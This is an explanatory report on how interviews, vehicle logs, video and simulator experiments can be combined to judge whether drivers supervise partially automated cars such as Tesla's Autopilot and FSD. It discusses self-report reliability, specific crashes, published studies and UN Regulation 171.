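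Invented reasons undermine some conclusions more than others. If a driver brakes and says the car should have slowed for a cyclist, whether the cyclist actually made him brake doesn't matter for tracking, but it does matter for judging his supervision. If he braked out of habit and noticed the cyclist only afterwards, he wasn't watching as well as his account implies.

### Whether self-reports predict anything on record

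Researchers have argued for years about whether the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) predicts accidents. James Reason and colleagues published a 50-item version in 1990 that distinguished unintentional errors from deliberate violations. If drivers' answers are accurate, those who report more errors or violations should also have more accidents.

Drivers who report more violations and errors also tend to report more accidents, but the relationships are weak. Across 67 samples with 57,480 people, de Winter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between reported violations and self-reported accidents, which means that differences in reported violations account for less than 2% of the variation in reported accidents. For errors, the correlation was 0.09.

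In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline (2011) tested the questionnaire on four samples of private and professional drivers. It predicted the accidents drivers reported but not the recorded ones. They attributed this to common method variance, which arises when two measures correlate partly because they were obtained in the same way. For example, a driver who wants to look good will leave out both violations and accidents, while a candid driver will report both, so the correlation reflects candour more than driving.

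In a later reanalysis that included many unpublished results, *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) found much larger effects in studies of self-reported accidents than in studies of recorded ones. They estimated that the true correlation between violations and accidents was very close to zero, below 0.07.

De Winter and colleagues' main defence is that accidents are too rare for any measure to predict them well. They simulated five million drivers with different levels of risk and correlated each driver's true risk with the number of accidents that driver had. If drivers have *m* accidents each on average, the highest correlation that a perfect measure of risk could reach in this simulation is

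√(*m* / (*m* + 1))

Drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents each over three years. With so few accidents, the correlation between drivers' true accident risk and the number of accidents they report can be at most 0.58. Official records typically contain about 0.16 accidents per driver, which lowers the maximum to 0.37, so even someone who knew exactly how dangerous each driver was could predict recorded accidents only moderately well.

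This is a good argument, but it probably explains only part of the gap. If rarity were the whole explanation, the correlation of 0.13 for self-reported accidents would fall to about 0.13 × 0.37 / 0.58 = 0.08 for recorded ones. De Winter and colleagues found averages of 0.04 for violations and −0.03 for errors. With only seven samples for violations and four for errors, the difference between 0.08 and 0.04 could be chance, but it is in the direction that common method variance would produce.

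Recorded speed is a better test, because researchers can measure it on any trip without waiting for a crash. Across 20 samples with 6,353 drivers, reported violations correlated at 0.24 with recorded speed. Most of those drivers came from a single study, which measured the speed of 5,047 drivers unobtrusively and found a correlation of about 0.23. People who say they break the rules tend to drive faster, but the correlation is far too weak to predict an individual's speed. Reported errors correlated at −0.08 with speed, which is hard to interpret because a driver who misreads signs doesn't necessarily drive fast.

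Asking the same people more than once also helps. De Winter and colleagues analysed 975 new drivers who had answered the DBQ four times in their first three years. Combining the four surveys raised the correlation between violations and self-reported accidents from 0.14 to 0.24. Some of the increase may reflect differences in candour, because the same people reported both the violations and the accidents.

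The DBQ results suggest that, in interviews about partial automation, drivers' accounts of what they chose to do are more reliable than their accounts of their mistakes. Drivers know if they have chosen to hang a weight on the steering wheel, but they don't know that they failed to notice a stopped car unless something draws their attention to it.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The sheriff's office said in a statement that the driver reported having "an automated driving assistance system engaged at the time of the crash" (*US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*, The Straits Times, 2026).

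Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, added on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said the car reached 73 mph and that the driver still had the pedal down after the crash. This account needed independent confirmation because Tesla had an obvious interest in it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency investigating the crash, provided most of that confirmation on 15 July. Its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised). Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The speed limit was 30 mph. Security camera footage showed the car going straight on at a junction where through traffic has to turn right.

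The driver was right that assistance was engaged, but this statement left out that the driver was pressing the accelerator to the floor. A driver can override a system that is still engaged, so an interviewer who asked only "Was it on?" would record a crash under automation and miss the override.

Some of the coverage also goes further than the investigators' findings. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reports the finding about the accelerator under a headline in which a human is steering the car. In its report, the NTSB doesn't state who or what was steering, or that the system had disengaged, and it has yet to determine the probable cause.

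The car's data are incomplete too, because they show the position of the pedal but not whether the driver meant to press it, mistook it for the brake or was unaware of what his foot was doing. Overriding the automation counts as an intervention whatever the reason, so a researcher who treated every intervention as a sign of good supervision would have to count this one in the driver's favour.

### Why an admission counts for more than a denial

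Drivers have good reasons to hide that they fell asleep at the wheel and little reason to claim it falsely, so most who admit it are telling the truth. A driver who denies it may have stayed awake, may be hiding it, or may not have noticed falling asleep.

Drivers' reluctance to admit dozing at the wheel makes their denials less reliable but hardly affects the reliability of their admissions. Suppose 100 out of 200 drivers have dozed. If 70% of them admit it and 2% of the others falsely say they dozed, 70 of the 72 admissions (97%) are true, but only 98 of the 128 denials (77%) are. If only half of those who dozed admit it, 96% of the admissions are still true, but the share of true denials falls to 66%.

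Drivers may still exaggerate their admissions. Enthusiasts may overstate what their car can do, and talkative drivers may repeat someone else's story as their own. In the 2022 interviews, inconsistent coding may be a bigger problem than lying, because the same remark counted as complacency in one paper and as better awareness in another.

Drivers also admit more readily to things they consider harmless. *The relationship between self-reported and actual driving-related behaviours* (Bailey and Wundersitz, 2019) reviewed twenty studies and found the relationship inconsistent and problematic. Among other remedies, it recommends identifying people who wrongly believe that behaviours such as speeding are quite safe. If more Tesla owners interviewed now admit to driving hands-free than in 2022, they may simply be more willing to say so because Tesla has since allowed it.

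An admission is weaker evidence if it also gives the speaker an excuse. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators he was asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not independently confirmed that FSD was active. He admitted to being asleep, but his claim that FSD was on could shift some of the blame to the car, so it needs checking against the car's data. The claim could still be true, as the Katy driver's similar statement turned out to be.

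### Correcting for drivers who keep quiet

If some complacent drivers keep quiet, 46 out of 103 is an underestimate. Assuming that nobody confesses falsely, the correction is

true share = observed share / share of complacent drivers who speak up

If 70% of complacent drivers report their complacency, the true share of complacent drivers is 0.447 / 0.70 = 64%, or about 66 of the 103 drivers. If only 50% report it, the true share is 89%, or about 92 drivers. The reporting rate can't be below 44.7%, because the number of complacent drivers would then exceed the sample size.

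False admissions work in the other direction. If *s* is the share of complacent drivers who speak up, and *f* is the share of other drivers who end up in the count by mistake, then

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

| Complacent drivers who speak up | No false admissions | 5% of the others counted by mistake | 10% of the others counted by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
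| 90% | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 70% | 64% | 61% | 58% |
| 50% | 89% | 88% | 87% |

The result changes much more when complacent drivers don't admit their complacency than when other drivers falsely admit to it. If 70% of complacent drivers admit it, more than half of the sample is complacent, even if one in ten of the other drivers is counted by mistake.

The 70% and 50% are assumptions, so the table shows how sensitive the count is to the share of drivers who mention a behaviour, but it can't replace the count. A researcher could measure that share by filming and interviewing the same drivers. Each behaviour would need its own measurement, because people probably mention one-handed driving far more freely than sleep. If only 30% of the drivers whose minds wandered or who fell asleep had said so, the 15 who did would represent 50 drivers, nearly half the sample.

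The correction also treats complacency as either present or absent, so a driver who checks his phone once a month counts the same as one who works on a laptop. It applies only to these 103 people, because correcting for silence doesn't make volunteers from Tesla forums typical of Tesla owners.

### What only the driver can tell

Despite these errors, interviews can reveal things that recordings miss or make look innocent, most clearly when drivers use workarounds. The steering-wheel sensor registered the purse full of pennies as a driver's hand, so a researcher relying on its data would have counted the purse's owner as attentive. A camera pointed at the wheel could have shown the purse, but not how carefully the driver had chosen its weight. Researchers can therefore use interviews to learn which of their other measurements to distrust.

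Drivers' reasons can also change the meaning of ordinary data. Nordhoff and colleagues counted 22 drivers under overreliance on Autopilot, a category that includes drivers who expected it to keep them safer when they were distracted or impaired, or in bad weather. A log might show that someone switched Autopilot on at night in the rain, but not that he did so because he felt unfit to drive and was counting on the car to make up for his mistakes, even though he was supposed to be supervising it. An interviewer who hears this learns of a risk missing from the log, even if the driver is wrong about some of his motives.

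Interviews can also uncover misunderstandings before they cause harm. A driver who has never used Autopilot at a roundabout may wrongly believe that it can handle one. His driving data will look normal until he tries it, but an interviewer can discover the belief beforehand by asking him what the car would do there.

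## Combining interviews with driving data and experiments

Researchers who interview a driver about the same few seconds they recorded can check the driver's account against the recording and use the account to interpret the recording.

### Ways to join an interview to a record

In a cued interview, which psychologists call stimulated recall, the interviewer shows the driver a video of himself driving, or the log of the drive, and asks about a particular moment. This helps drivers recall ordinary two-second glances, which they otherwise forget. But a driver who watches himself pick up a phone may explain the video as any other viewer would, without remembering anything. The interviewer should therefore get an account before showing any recording, and keep that account even if the driver later corrects it.

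Drivers can record short voice reports while their thoughts are fresh. A device in the car might beep and ask, "Was your mind on the road just before the beep?" This can reveal lapses that the driver would never have noticed. But the beep also brings the driver's mind back to the road, so frequent beeps would change the attention that researchers want to measure. One or two beeps a day, at random times in easy traffic, are probably enough. A one-minute report after parking doesn't disturb the drive, but it includes only what the driver remembers.

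A simulator lets researchers stage the same dangerous event for every participant and ask about it minutes later. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017), in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, filmed 14 people in a simulated self-driving car at a Nissan research centre. The car stopped at roadworks and at an accident, where participants could take over or wait for a remote supervisor to guide the car past. The researchers then asked them why they had made their choice.

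Several testers said they would trust the car with their own safety more readily than with that of friends or family, and one said he would switch the automation off if his partner were in the car. Video of people riding alone could not have shown this. But the testers were predicting what they would do on real roads while knowing they were safe in a simulator, and most of them worked for the car company.

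Interviews can also explain patterns in fleet data, the logs from thousands of customers' cars. Suppose attention warnings escalate less often after owners have had a system for three months. The owners may be watching the road more closely, or they may have learned when the reminder comes, as IIHS found many Autopilot users did. The logs could look the same in both cases. Researchers could interview ten owners whose warnings fell sharply and ten whose warnings did not, and ask what they do when a reminder appears. Their answers would suggest what causes the pattern, and researchers could use the fleet data to measure how common it is.

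### Watching drivers on public roads

An early on-road study, *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018), shows how much drivers can leave out of their own accounts. The researchers analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot for about 40 minutes on roads and motorways in Warwickshire, England. Four cameras recorded the controls, the instrument display, the road and the cabin, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

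| What the coders saw | Times | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual reminder to hold the wheel | 20 | 11 |
| Reminder that escalated to a sound | 7 | 5 |
| Driver wrong about whether Autopilot was on | 5 | 4 |
| Other activities, such as drinking coffee | 3 | 2 |
| Order to take over immediately | 2 | 2 |
| Deliberate test of the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Collision warning | 1 | 1 |

One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and held both hands just off the wheel, ready to grab it. A slight touch had already switched Autopilot off, so nobody was steering. When the car did not leave the main road, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

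In an interview, that driver would probably have described a careful experiment with hands ready to take over. A log would have shown Autopilot switching off after a small steering input, which looks like an ordinary intervention. The researchers could recognise the mistake only because they could combine what the display showed, what the driver's hands did and what the driver said.

Banks and colleagues report 21.75 minutes of hands-free driving in about eight hours, but this is a minimum. The car gave its first reminder after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a sound 15 seconds later. Twenty reminders at 60 seconds each and seven sounds at a further 15 seconds each add up to exactly 21.75 minutes, so the total seems to leave out every hands-free period shorter than a minute.

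The video also could not always show why drivers acted as they did. After a false collision warning, one driver took over and never switched Autopilot back on. Banks and colleagues suggest that false alarms can damage trust, which is plausible, but the driver may have preferred to drive. A cued interview on arrival could have established the reason.

They conclude that drivers should no longer have a monitoring role, and should either keep control of steering or speed or hand over driving altogether. Twelve people driving for 40 minutes is too little evidence to support that conclusion alone, and the argument rests mostly on older research about how badly people keep watch. The video also came from an earlier experiment in which researchers prompted drivers to hand over and take back control, so some of the behaviour was not spontaneous.

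Newer studies have followed drivers as they got used to the technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes two groups of ten drivers, one using adaptive cruise control in a Range Rover Evoque and the other using Pilot Assist in a Volvo S90. Recording drivers over time can reveal a change that a single drive would miss. Researchers would still have to interview the drivers to learn whether they had decided that looking away was safe or hadn't noticed that they were doing it more.

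### The 2026 simulator study

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure meaningful human control, which was not the purpose of the Warwickshire analysis or the 2022 Tesla interviews. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, they turned three of the four properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues into ratings and compared the ratings with what drivers did at the wheel.

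The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a two-way country road, and participants could not use the pedals. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles while five others came the other way.

The automation steered along a prerecorded path, and the participants shared the steering with it in one of two ways:

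- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at the same time, and each could feel the other's force through it.
- In traded control, any force from the driver above a small threshold (0.2 newton metres) gave the driver full control. The automation began to take the steering back once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

Each person drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four in each mode, in random order. On every automated drive, the car's path led into a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might fail to recognise objects correctly and that they had to step in.

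After each drive, the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered having enough control, being understood by the car, understanding the car, working together with it, feeling responsible, feeling safe and trusting the car. At the end, the participants answered written questions about good and bad experiences of each kind.

The recordings favoured shared control on four of the eight measures that the researchers had made predictions about:

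| Measure | Traded compared with shared control |
| --- | --- |
| Time to react to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer |
| Greatest steering force by the driver | 0.57 higher |
| Closest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 shorter |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 lower |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the automation's path | No clear difference |

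The difference in takeovers means little, because George and colleagues counted a takeover in traded control only when the driver pushed hard enough to switch off the automation's steering, but in shared control whenever the driver and automation began to push against each other. They also detected the driver's first reaction differently in each mode, which may account for part of the gap in reaction time. The longer time to collision doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that shared control was safer here.

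The main finding was that the more steering conflict there was on a drive, the lower the driver rated the statement that the car had understood his or her intentions (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). The researchers measured conflict by multiplying the driver's force by the automation's whenever the two opposed each other.

George and colleagues tested 15 such links between ratings and behaviour, and this was the only one that came out as predicted. With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, at least one false positive would be unsurprising, but this result would remain significant even after a strict correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0033. Because it is a correlation, it leaves open the possibility that drivers who already felt misunderstood pushed harder.

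George and colleagues point out that the car followed the same kind of fixed path whatever the driver intended. A driver who says "it knows what I want" in an interview may therefore mean only that the steering felt smooth. The remark is weak evidence of tracking, which requires the car to behave differently when the relevant reasons change.

One other link was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Perhaps a late, large correction feels more like an achievement than an early nudge. The result would not be significant after the strict statistical correction, so it may be chance. If it is real, asking drivers whether they were in control could give misleading answers.

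The written comments helped to explain the ratings. Participants felt in control when they could easily override the car and had continuous access to the steering. They felt that the car was taking control away when forces opposed their intentions. In traded control, the abrupt changes took effort to get used to.

Some drivers said they felt less responsible on straight, quiet roads, or when they had let go of the wheel in traded control. One felt less responsible in shared control when the steering forced them into a move. Another felt more responsible because they did not trust the system. The average responsibility ratings were fairly high in both modes and did not clearly differ, so these differences would not have been visible from the averages alone. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that they were responsible, which may partly explain the high ratings.

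The study is a good example of how to link ratings to behaviour, but it is poorly suited to studying complacency because participants met a failure on all eight automated drives and spent about 14 minutes driving in the main experiment. Someone whose Tesla has worked well for a year has driven for far longer and seen few failures. The comments were also written, so nobody could ask a follow-up question.

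### A four-week study of 30 drivers

A study on real roads could fill that gap by recording 30 owners of the same system for four weeks and holding three cued interviews with each of them. The team would use registration records or dealers to recruit ten new owners, ten who have had the system for about a year and ten long-term users.

Technicians fit cameras that show the driver's face, the wheel and lap, the feet, the instrument display and the road. The foot camera is worth fitting because pedal data can't show a foot hovering over the brake. A data logger records speed, steering force, pedal positions, warnings, the automation's mode and the software version, all on the same clock as the video. Before recruiting, the team has to confirm that it can read these signals without the manufacturer's help, or get the manufacturer's agreement in writing. Regular passengers have to consent too.

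For the first three days, participants drive without automation, which gives researchers a baseline for old habits such as reading at the wheel. After that they drive as they like. If each drives an hour a day on 20 days, the study produces 600 hours of video. Coders watch every warning and intervention, plus a random sample of one-minute clips from each type of road.

Being interviewed may make people drive more carefully. To measure this, the team randomly assigns half the drivers to interviews on days 10, 19 and 28, and the other half to days 17, 23 and 28. Between days 11 and 17, only the first group has had an interview. If that group looks at the road much more than the other group during that week, the interview is a likely cause. With 15 people in each group, the team could detect only a large effect.

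Each interview covers three moments from the previous two days: the latest intervention, the longest glance away from the road, and an uneventful minute chosen at random. The team picks them by this rule so that neither the driver nor the interviewer can choose flattering ones. The interview then follows a fixed order:

1. The driver describes the moment from memory, with only the time and place as a prompt.
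2. The interviewer plays the road video and asks what the driver noticed and expected the car to do.
3. The interviewer plays the cabin video and shows the log, and asks whether the driver wants to change anything.
4. The interviewer asks why the driver acted as he or she did, and who would have been responsible for a crash.

The road video comes before the cabin video because it shows what the driver could have seen but not what the driver did. One group codes the recordings and another codes the interviews, and neither sees the other's results until both have finished.

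The study would answer the criteria for human control from different sources:

| Criterion | Main source |
| --- | --- |
| The car behaves as specified | Log and road video, compared with the manual for that software version |
| The driver feels safe and trusts the car | Interview, before any video |
| The driver knows the rules and the system's limits | Questions about what the car would do, with an answer key |
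| The driver watches the road and stays ready | Cabin and foot video, with the interview for thoughts and expectations |
| The driver can correct the car in time | Log of real interventions, and a simulator test |
| The driver accepts responsibility | Interview |
| Responsibility matches ability | Log of the time available, and the driver's account of what was possible |

The simulator test is necessary because nobody should stage a failure on a public road. One session at the end of the four weeks would be enough, with the system failing once, without warning, after a long, dull drive.

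The study would also measure how often drivers mention their own lapses. The correction for silent drivers used an assumed rate. If the video shows 20 drivers using a phone and 14 of them say so before seeing the video, the reporting rate is 70%. With only 20 drivers, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the rate would still be quite uncertain.

### When the account and the record disagree

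The team needs to decide before the first interview what to do when a driver's account and the recording conflict. These examples are invented.

| The driver says | The record shows | What to code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I was watching the road." | Eyes on a phone for four seconds | A lapse that the driver didn't report |
| "I took over from the car." | The system had switched itself off two seconds earlier | Mode confusion, not a planned intervention |
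| "I was miles away." | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | A lapse that the video couldn't show |
| "I read a text on that bridge." | Clear video, no phone in sight | No lapse at that moment; ask whether it was another trip |

If the driving data show a lapse that the driver denies or leaves out, the coder relies on the data for anything a camera or sensor can measure, such as hand position, gaze, pedal use and system mode. The coder keeps the driver's statement on file because it shows what he noticed about his own driving, and shouldn't call it a lie.

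If a driver reports a lapse that the record doesn't show, the coder first checks whether the record could have shown it. An admission of mind-wandering counts, because video can't rule it out. If the driver admits to holding a phone at a given moment but clear video shows otherwise, the admission doesn't count for that moment, though it may be true of another day.

Both rules depend on accurate recordings. If the steering sensor registered a weight as a hand, or low sun obscured the camera's view, the recording is no reason to correct the driver's account. Coders should mark poor recordings as unusable before they read the interview, or they may be tempted to discard the ones that don't fit it.

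### What to report

Two checklists cover the interview part of such a study. COREQ, the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research, has 32 items on the research team, the study design and the analysis. SRQR, the Standards for Reporting Qualitative Research, has 21 items and suits a wider range of qualitative methods. Both include details that authors easily forget to report, such as the interviewer's relationship with the participants. A study of partial automation has to report more than these items, because neither checklist was written for cars whose behaviour can change overnight with a software update.

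Readers need the full list of questions, in order and with their exact wording, and the point at which the interviewer showed each recording. They also need the codebook, including its exclusion rules. The team should report how many drivers, trips and clips it excluded, and the reason for each exclusion.

A report should state how many drivers each count is out of. "Twelve drivers looked at a phone" could mean 12 of 30, or 12 of the 18 with usable video. A better version would be "Of 30 drivers, 26 had usable video; 12 of these looked at a phone, and 8 of the 12 said so before seeing the recording." If all 30 had usable video and 12 looked at a phone, the 95% confidence interval for drivers in general would be about 23% to 59%, provided the 30 were a random sample.

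Reports of coder agreement need the underlying counts as well as a summary statistic. In the simulator study, George and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of −0.20, which looks like agreement worse than chance. They also report the counts that explain this value. Both coders marked 38 of 57 factors as present, only one coder marked each of the other 19, and they marked none as absent together. For a list like this, the 67% overlap is the most useful figure. The coders disagreed on the remaining third of the factors until they discussed them and settled on a list of 47.

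The software version matters for each car and each trip because an update during a study can change what the driver has to supervise. Banks and colleagues give theirs as "version 7.x", which is too vague to show exactly what the car could do. Results from before and after an update belong in separate columns.

### Regulators and crash investigators

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to SAE Level 2. In the regulation, "driver disengagement" means that the driver is not attending to the road, rather than that the automation has been switched off. Manufacturers must show that the system keeps the driver engaged, helps the driver know which mode the system is in, discourages overreliance and leaves enough time to react.

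The car has to check both hands and eyes. In the original version of the regulation, above 10 km/h, the sequence for a driver who looks away and never looks back is:

| Latest time | What the car must do |
| --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | Tell the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Escalate the warning with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Order the driver to take control |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop |

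At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in five seconds and 650 metres in 18. Drivers could learn to keep each glance away from the road just under the limit, so manufacturers must also have a strategy for repeated short glances. Looking back at the road for as little as a fifth of a second may count as renewed attention, depending on the situation.

The regulation states that these checks cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the task, which is its main weakness. It also states that approval authorities cannot guarantee that drivers read or understand the information they get. Interviews test understanding well and can uncover at least some lapses of attention, but they are not among the three required kinds of validation: an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, physical tests and data from cars in use. A manufacturer could still offer interviews as supporting evidence,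 and George and colleagues suggest using assessments of human control in this way.

The yearly reports that manufacturers must file would benefit most from interviews. The reports have to include injury and airbag crashes, the distance driven, the times the car had to stop because the driver didn't respond, and the times the system switched itself off. They don't have to include interventions by the driver or warnings that the driver obeyed. Someone who looks up at every warning and then returns to his phone would not appear in them, and neither would a driver who narrowly avoids a crash every week. Regulators could ask for a small interview study each year alongside these figures, with drivers sampled from the fleet data.

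The case for combining these methods grows stronger as the rules loosen. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council criticises amendments that let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, including during hands-off driving on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records that the UN working party sent the draft to a vote in June 2026. Norway welcomed the improved attention checks but warned that the changes might bring these systems too close to automated driving. If drivers may take their hands off the wheel, hand position is little guide to whether they are supervising the car, and researchers have to rely more on where drivers look and what they expected the car to do.

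Crash investigators already compare interviews with drivers, passengers and witnesses against vehicle data, video and phone records. In the Katy crash, the data confirmed the driver's statement that the system was on and also showed that he had overridden it. Investigators should take the driver's account before showing any data, for the same reason that researchers should. They also have to allow for a driver who is injured, has a lawyer or faces prosecution.

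When a driver has died, investigators have to ask other people what he knew about the system. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. According to his family, he had complained that the car had veered towards the same barrier before. The NTSB found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The phone records alone would suggest that he trusted the car too much, but his family's account suggests that he knew its weakness and had reason to watch for it. Together they show that a driver can know where the system fails and still not be watching the road when he gets there.
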